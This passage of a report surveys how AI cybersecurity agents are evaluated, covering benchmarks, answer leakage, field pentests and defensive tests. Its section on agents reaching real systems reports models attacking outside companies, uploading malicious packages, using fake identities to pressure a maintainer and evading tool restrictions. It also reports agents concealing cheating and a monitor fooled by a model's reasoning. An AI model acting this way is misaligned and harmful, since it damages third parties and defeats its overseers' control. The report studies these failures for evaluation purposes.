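where P′ is the repaired program. The agent doesn't see the security tests or the locations of the flaws. An automatic validator also scores the reference solution, which must earn exactly 100 points, and deliberately weakened versions of it, which may earn at most 80. If a task still fails these checks after ten rounds of correction, the system discards it. The checks establish that the tests accept one correct repair, but a different correct repair could still fail.

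SecProbe, by Luo and colleagues, has 353 tasks in six programming languages, covering 151 types of weakness. They tested nine models, each with two scaffolds, and the best repaired 28.33%. Repair scores on CyberGym-E2E were above 80%, but agents there started with an input that triggered the flaw, whereas agents in SecProbe had to find every planted flaw themselves. The difference in scores is therefore not a reliable measure of answer leakage.

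The tasks are less realistic because AI agents wrote the programs and chose where to put the flaws. Human programmers make mistakes through haste, misunderstanding or years of small changes, and these mistakes may look quite different from planted flaws. Tasks also stop being new once evaluators publish them, so the system has to keep producing more.

That makes scores harder to repeat, because two agents may receive different tasks. SecProbe handles this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing:

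P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the agent's ability, β is the task's difficulty, and α is how sharply the task separates stronger agents from weaker ones. When θ = β, the agent succeeds half the time. The amount of information a task gives about an agent is α²p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of success. With α = 1, this is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.95, so a task the agent almost always solves is about a fifth as informative as one it solves half the time. SecProbe reached similar estimates of ability with up to 29.5% fewer tasks by choosing or writing tasks near the agents' level.

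The method assumes that a single number can describe an agent's ability. If an agent is good at repairing web applications but poor at fixing memory errors, its estimated ability will depend partly on which tasks it was given.

### Reviewing and comparing runs

Transcript review preserves realism by letting evaluators keep the open web and discard any run in which the agent found the answer online. It takes a lot of work, and two reviewers may disagree about whether a page was a helpful example or a solution. Evaluators also can't rely on agents to report their own cheating. In AISI's tests, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

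Another option is to run the same tasks with and without search. Both ordinary documentation and leaked answers can raise the score with search, so separating their effects requires a third condition in which search works but solutions are blocked. Suppose an agent scores 40% without search, 48% with solutions blocked and 70% on the open web. Permitted material accounts for 8 of the 30 additional points. The other 22 probably come from leaked answers, although blocking a site may also remove useful pages.

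One partial example of such a comparison comes from outside security. According to CAISI's *Background* (2025), the evaluation company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many test collections. Blocking the site lowered performance by about 15%. CAISI doesn't specify whether this drop was measured on all the questions or only on those with answers on the site.

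Running three conditions triples the cost, and the differences between them are noisy on a small benchmark. Still, this is the only one of these methods that measures how much documentation helps. The others are meant only to remove leaked answers.

### When agents under test reached real systems

Open internet access can also let an agent act on systems outside the test, and this happened repeatedly in 2026. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a security test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs in which seven models had to find protected data on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

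Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

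AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of a closed environment. The access was meant to let them download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, and nobody had told the agents not to use the open internet against outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within its limits, though agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions.

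The incident also affected the measurements, because one agent left public messages and accounts online that agents in later runs found and used. Evaluators normally treat repeated runs as separate attempts, but here an earlier run had changed the conditions for later ones. Resetting the test machines wouldn't have prevented this, because the material was on an outside site.

Anthropic's own incidents had a different cause. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes four cases involving seven runs. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

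Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public collection of Python software, from which 15 systems installed it, and then used stolen login details to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copying user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified the accounts as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after failing to find a way to end its task.

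Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to a simulation. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When it edited Mythos 5's transcript to make the real setting clearer, the model continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. A prompt that calls the environment a simulation is therefore a weak safeguard.

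Anthropic first had an agent search for incidents in about 141,000 transcripts where internet access seemed possible, but this search missed a group that included the fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious. One of its monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the tool to treat the environment as simulated.

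In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a further, less severe group of cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server and got around restrictions on data or on its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also ended live web access in its internal evaluations.

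AISI paused its highest-risk security tests after the July incident. By October it had added tighter network controls, monitoring during each run and a review of how it designs tests, and was resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built a monitor that blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's new system alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and pauses the activity if they can't resolve it in that time.

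Closing the internet connection stops agents from looking up answers or attacking outsiders, but it also cuts them off from current documentation. Evaluators can put a copy of the manuals inside the test network, but they then have to select and update them. They also have to check that the task can still be solved with the resources left inside the network. AISI now does this, and Anthropic has added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests to see whether a model stops or tries to get around the restrictions.

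## Performance on real systems

A company considering a security agent needs to know how the agent will perform on the company's own network. Documentation retrieval and staged testing might each make agents better at real work, or make benchmark scores a better guide to which agents do that work well, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Two claims, two experiments

To test whether documentation improves real work, an evaluator could run one agent on many systems whose owners have agreed to a test. The agent would have documentation for a random half of the systems and none for the rest. The evaluator would then compare valid findings, false reports and costs between the two groups.

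Staged testing isn't part of the agent, so it can improve an agent only by showing developers what to fix. An experiment to measure this effect would need several teams that start from the same agent. Half of the teams would see a score for each stage, and the rest would see only the final results. After a few months, the evaluator would test every team's version on real systems.

The second claim concerns predictive validity, the degree to which a test score predicts a later result outside the test. Testing it requires many different agents, each with a benchmark score and a field score. For documentation, the evaluator would correlate the two scores across agents, once with benchmark runs that included documentation and once with runs that didn't. For stage scores, the evaluator would compare two ways of predicting the field score F:

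F = a + b·E

F = a + b·E + c₁S₁ + c₂S₂ + c₃S₃ + c₄S₄ + c₅S₅

Here E is the agent's end-to-end success rate on the benchmark, S₁ to S₅ are its scores on five stages, and the evaluator estimates the other numbers from the data. The second formula has seven such numbers, so it can match the results of seven agents perfectly even if the stage scores are random. The evaluator therefore has to estimate them from one group of agents and check the formula's predictions on another.

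A design choice can improve agents' performance without making a benchmark a better predictor of performance on real systems, and vice versa. If documentation adds ten points to every agent's score, both on the benchmark and in the field, the agents have improved but the benchmark predicts no better than before. If it helps some agents and hurts others, as the calendar documentation did in Agent-Diff, average performance may not change, but a benchmark that includes documentation could still better predict how agents will perform when they have it.

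### Ten professionals on a university network

The closest thing to a field test is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025), in which agents and people attacked the same live network at a large research university's computer science department. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks, five of which were reachable only through the university's private connection. Everyone started with an ordinary student account.

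The ten professionals each received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. Six existing agents also took part, along with two versions of ARTEMIS, a scaffold the team built for long tasks. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor model assigns jobs to sub-agents that work in parallel, and another component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ARTEMIS versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

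Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical complexity:

score = Σᵢ (Wᵢ + Cᵢ)

Cᵢ = Dᵢ + Xᵢ if the participant exploited the flaw

Cᵢ = Dᵢ − 0.2·Xᵢ if the participant only confirmed it

W ranges from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, D is the difficulty of detecting the flaw, and X is the difficulty of exploiting it. A critical flaw with D = 2 and X = 5 is worth 15 points if exploited and 9 if only confirmed.

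| Place | Participant | Reports | Valid | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional 1 | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional 2 | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional 4 | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
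| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. The remaining three agents reported nothing, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance.

The ranking depends on the scoring. Professional 4 had the most severity points but came fourth, and the low complexity score implies that this person confirmed most of the flaws without exploiting them. Lin and colleagues chose to reward difficult exploits, although penetration testers normally start with the easy ones. A client who mainly wanted a list of serious flaws to fix might well have preferred Professional 4's report to the winner's.

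The AI agent ARTEMIS filed false reports at a higher rate than the human professionals. The university's reviewers rejected seven of its 22 reports and two of the professionals' 71, counting duplicates. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

The paper's abstract says some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The mixed-model version, which came second, cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. Over ten hours, the GPT-5 version cost about $30 per valid finding and the mixed-model version about $66. The professionals would have averaged about $87 if each had worked ten hours at $60. The per-finding figures don't account for the severity of the flaws, and they exclude the cost of the researcher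 who watched every agent in case it had to be stopped.

Agents and people also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control device with a graphical web page. ARTEMIS had trouble with the page, looked up known flaws in the device's software online, and reported some minor misconfigurations instead. But it broke into an old server, and none of the professionals did, because their browsers would not open the server's outdated encrypted connection.

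The conditions were still easier than in a real attack, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Real penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, and each agent had only one scored run.

### Hints on the live network

Lin and colleagues also tried hints on the real network, a rare use of a staged method outside a test environment. They chose four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS then tried to find each one at five levels of help, from a detailed hint down to just the name of the machine, with up to two hours per attempt.

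The agent found every vulnerability at at least one level, and eight of its 20 attempts succeeded. Lin and colleagues conclude that its main difficulty was recognising vulnerabilities, not exploiting them. This agrees with the results for web applications in AgentCyberRange, where hints about location helped most.

The individual results are less consistent. The agent found the Windows flaw with a medium hint and with only the machine's name, but not with the most detailed hint. It had only one attempt per level, so this may be chance. When hints were vague, the agent often reported a different, minor flaw and moved on, so part of the problem was deciding when to stop looking.

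### A named target and a broad one

A more controlled test shows how much agents' performance depends on whether someone has already chosen the target. For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the cloud-security company Wiz and the testing lab Irregular built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real security incident. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received one website at a time and had to find a hidden flag.

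All three models solved the same nine challenges. Counting failed attempts, six challenges cost less than $1 per success and three cost between $1 and $10. On the three more expensive challenges, the agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs. At 30%, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), which is why Wiz Research and Irregular count these challenges as solved.

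In the second condition, the agents received the domain that hosted all the challenges and had to choose their own targets. They solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The websites and their flaws were the same, so the difference came from having to choose targets. The agents jumped between sites and tested them superficially, whereas a human tester narrowed the search after seeing something promising. Each success still cost less than $10, which an attacker could easily afford.

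The broad test also had flags, which made it easier than real work. Finding a flag confirms that the agent has succeeded and can stop. Without flags, the agents tended to report false findings and exaggerate minor ones.

Wiz Research and Irregular also describe a real break-in that they investigated with an agent. The agent started from three directories that a scan had found on the affected server. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour, all on those directories, and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a much larger scan and in about five minutes found a management page that still had its default password.

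The investigator had the advantage of watching the agent fail first, but the case still shows a difference between stage tests and real work. A stage test supplies correct and complete input. Here the supplied directories were real but left out the one that mattered, and the agent didn't question them. An agent that scores well when evaluators supply the earlier results might be especially vulnerable to this mistake, though nobody seems to have measured it.

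### Counting valid findings

Most real targets have several vulnerabilities and no flag to capture. *From Controlled to the Wild* scores agents by the number of valid vulnerabilities they report instead of whether they reach a single goal. The method comes mainly from Ethiack, a company that sells automated penetration testing.

Experts first list the known vulnerabilities in a target. A language model then compares every report from the agent with every entry on the list and records all plausible matches. Finally, an algorithm pairs as many reports with entries as possible, using each report and entry at most once.

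The last step is needed because a vague report can match more than one flaw. Suppose a banking site exposes other customers' data on both its transfer page and its account page. An agent submits one report that could describe either flaw and two that clearly describe the account page. If the evaluator paired the vague report with the account page, neither of the other two would have a match, and the agent would get credit for only one flaw. The algorithm pairs the vague report with the transfer page instead, so the agent gets credit for two flaws, and the remaining report counts as a duplicate.

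Experts also check the unmatched reports for real flaws missing from the list. Security researchers classified 50 reports by hand to test the automatic matching. GPT-5.4 Mini, the model chosen to do the matching, got about one of the 50 wrong.

The experiment used three applications with 108 listed vulnerabilities. Agents received only a web address and an instruction to find and exploit everything they could. The team tested two penetration-testing systems, Strix and PentAGI, with four models each, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of the nine combinations attacked every application three times. The comparison below uses the published differences between the four best combinations.

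| Agent | Precision | Recall compared with Claude Code | F1 compared with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | | |
| PentAGI, Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | −1.5 points | −4.4 points |
| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | 82% | −15.4 points | −14.5 points |
| Strix, Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | −18.8 points | −16.8 points |

Claude Code had the best F1 and was the cheapest and fastest, although it is a general programming agent. Its lead in F1 over PentAGI with the same model could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Nearly one in five of Claude Code's reports was false, so a company with few analysts might prefer Strix, which missed more flaws but would waste much less of their time.

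Combining the findings of three runs helped some systems more than others. Recall nearly doubled for Strix with Sonnet 4.6, and most of its reports were still correct. PentAGI with the same model accumulated so many false reports that its F₀.₅, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, fell below its single-run average.

In a hypothetical example, an application has 60 flaws, and three runs each report 20 real flaws and 5 false ones. The runs find mostly the same real flaws but make different false reports, so together they report 26 real flaws and 15 false ones.

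| | Real | False | Precision | Recall | F1 | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 20 | 5 | 80% | 33% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Three runs combined | 26 | 15 | 63% | 43% | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The additional runs were worthwhile when judged by F1, but not by F₀.₅. The right measure depends on how much effort it takes to check a false report.

Two of the three targets are practice applications with deliberate flaws, and the third comes from a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Because these are practice targets rather than clients' systems, models may have seen public solutions in training. The method makes a test more like real work, but the paper doesn't compare its scores with results from Ethiack's clients.

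### Real products under fixed conditions

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests agents on current products, including phones, databases, routers and hosted software, instead of practice applications. The products have no planted flaws, and the agent isn't told where to look. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Irregular released a new benchmark in late June, when developers and testers were already redesigning their measurements to keep up with the models.

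Each challenge fixes the system, the security goal and the agent's starting position. For example, an agent may control an app with no special permissions on a real phone and have to read a file that belongs to another app. The agent proves it has succeeded by finding a hidden flag, and it can take any route to get there.

Nobody knows a solution in advance, so Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge is from features such as the product's defences and how thoroughly others have examined its code. It rates each challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite, and after the runs it compares these ratings with what the models achieved.

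Markers inside the systems reveal partial progress. On one phone, Irregular installed an app with a unique name. A web browser has no legitimate way to list the phone's apps, so an agent that started from the browser and mentions that name has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the goal.

The products change with every update, and a flaw stops being unknown once someone reports it. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time.

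Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved all 22 single tasks at least once, 7 of 11 multi-stage scenarios, and 19 of 197 challenges on real products. Its average success rate across attempts at the scenarios was 28%. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were switched off for these tests.

The fall from 100% to 10% is not due only to the difficulty of linking steps together, because the challenges on real products also require the agent to find unreported flaws in software that has been hardened for years. A success on these challenges is also worth far more. GPT-5.6 Sol found a way for a read-only user of a widely used database to take over the database server. Irregular estimates that finding this would normally take an experienced practitioner several days.

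Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the multi-stage scenarios, argues that models often do well on single tasks but fail to combine them. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but they seem to overstate it, since a model can score well on each step without being able to carry out the whole attack.

Access to current information mattered in one FrontierCyber run, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to escape from a restricted environment for running code. The model looked through the product's public source code and noticed a fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the flaw, and the model worked out how to exploit it within five hours of the fix's publication. Users received the fix four days later.

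Reading a newer version of the code was a legitimate part of the attack in Irregular's challenge, because a real intruder could have done the same. CAISI had counted this as cheating in its tests of software repair. Irregular didn't repeat the challenge without access to the source code, so the run shows that looking things up can be decisive on a real product, but not how often it is.

### Agents in security operations

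The most detailed test of defensive work comes from Elastic, a vendor of security-monitoring software, which tests models on a live copy of its own platform. The tools work, so agents open real cases and create real chat channels. The intrusion is synthetic, though, and a harmless file that every virus scanner is designed to flag stands in for the malicious one.

All the models use the same agent and written procedure. They receive 21 requests, three for each of seven kinds of work, which get progressively vaguer within each set of three. In the first, the user might attach an alert and ask whether it is serious, while in the last, the user says only that a machine is producing noise and asks whether the threat is real. Elastic records every tool call and removes the models' names before grading. An answer that should have relied on a tool gets at most 6 out of 10 if the agent never used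 it, which penalises an agent for declaring a file clean without checking.

In Elastic's published scores, 27 of 40 commercial models get 9 out of 10 for multi-step work, so this part of the test hardly separates them. Scores for alert analysis vary much more. Claude Opus 5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 9, while GPT-6 Astra scores 4, below the level at which Elastic recommends a model for the task. GPT-6 Astra is also one of the strongest models at attacking real products, so offensive ability is evidently a poor predictor of performance on this kind of defensive work. Elastic's instructions may also suit some models better than others.

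The overall scores are less useful. Claude Fable 5.1 ties for the best result as an agent but ranks near the bottom overall because it scored 0.00 on connecting alerts into attacks. The scale starts at 1, so the zeros may reflect technical failures, but Elastic doesn't explain them. With only three requests per category and one synthetic intrusion, small differences don't mean much either.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations. Most valued language models for writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority didn't trust them with detection or incident analysis because the models lacked knowledge of the particular organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because a large encrypted transfer at night looks like theft.

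To avoid that mistake, the model needed a record of what the organisation's own machines do at night, which a manual wouldn't include. Many security teams don't have such records in a form that a model can search. Several participants blamed their own teams for this more than they blamed the models.

Documentation did help in another case. A practitioner who had to read logs from a wireless network controller he didn't know gave the model the device's documentation before the logs, and he said this helped a lot. An engineer who had tried to write detection rules with a model had the opposite experience, because the model didn't know the products and mixed things up. Both accounts fit the idea that documentation matters most for unfamiliar tools, but they are recollections, not measurements.

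The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026, so some complaints concern models that are now old, though others may last longer. As participants handed over more work, they worried less about false alarms and more about attacks that nobody would notice because everyone had relied on the model.

### Evidence on prediction

None of these studies ran either of the two experiments. ARTEMIS, for example, could search the web, but no version of it ran without search. A brief search of preprints found no work comparing security benchmark scores with field results, though it did not separately cover field tests of documentation retrieval.

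The live network test does allow a small comparison, because three of its agents also have scores on Cybench.

| Agent | Cybench | Live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 points |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 points |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 points |

With GPT-5, ARTEMIS and CyAgent were almost equal on Cybench, where their percentages correspond to 18 and 17 successes out of 37. Lin and colleagues had expected little difference there, because ARTEMIS adds planning and endurance but no security knowledge, and short puzzles require little planning or endurance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent, which stopped after less than two hours while ARTEMIS kept working.

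The choice of model also had different effects in the two tests. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 11 points on Cybench but did slightly worse on the network. Three agents with one live run each can't establish how well Cybench predicts field results in general, but they show that a benchmark can miss a large difference between scaffolds.

*Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World* (Conde, 2026) reports that improvements on controlled benchmarks often didn't carry over when Ethiack's agent worked for real clients. Conde gives no figures. Ethiack has an interest in promoting its own evaluation method, but it has little reason to invent disappointing results for its own product.

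Stage scores also become less useful as predictors when models get very good at the stages. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved all 22 of Irregular's single tasks, so their scores on those tasks can't predict differences between them. Even when scores vary, a better intermediate result may not lead to a better final one. In the Java study, the retriever with the highest search score didn't lead to the safest code.

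Benchmarks can also underestimate agents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis in which performance on security tests kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, up to 50 million. A test that stops at 500,000 tokens would miss the gains from the next two tenfold increases, which an attacker with money and patience would pursue. For reasons like these, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats benchmark scores as proxies for selected attacking skills, not as estimates of the risk from a deployed system.

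### What stronger models have changed

The gap between benchmarks and real systems has narrowed in 2026, apparently in large part because the models have improved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Neither solved an Elite challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 10% in the earlier assessment, which used 197 challenges, and the difference shows why scores from different versions of the benchmark shouldn't be compared. Irregular reported the best scaffold's result in that earlier assessment. If it did so again, scaffolds may account for part of the gain.

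Results on simulated networks follow the same trend. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the institute had built. The agents that broke into outside systems during tests this year are further evidence of ability on real targets, but those tests were not designed to measure it.

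The evidence is more mixed for finding vulnerabilities than for exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. For discovery, it looked at field data from 21 organisations, which recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than their 2025 average, shortly after Anthropic had given selected companies access to the model.

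That is 3.6 times as many, but the companies were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. If spending on the search also rose 3.6-fold, the number of vulnerabilities found per dollar didn't change. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget.

Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly used several other AI scanners before, which may have already found almost everything that current models can find. Mythos Preview might find far more in code that has been examined less thoroughly.

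In published studies, agents still often fail to link the stages of an attack. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies in which agents lost track of passwords, login sessions and routes through the network between stages. The article appeared on the same day as the news of GPT-6's success on the institute's hardest network. The two don't necessarily conflict, since a review of that size must include many older models, and success on one simulated network doesn't show how reliably an agent keeps track of such details elsewhere.
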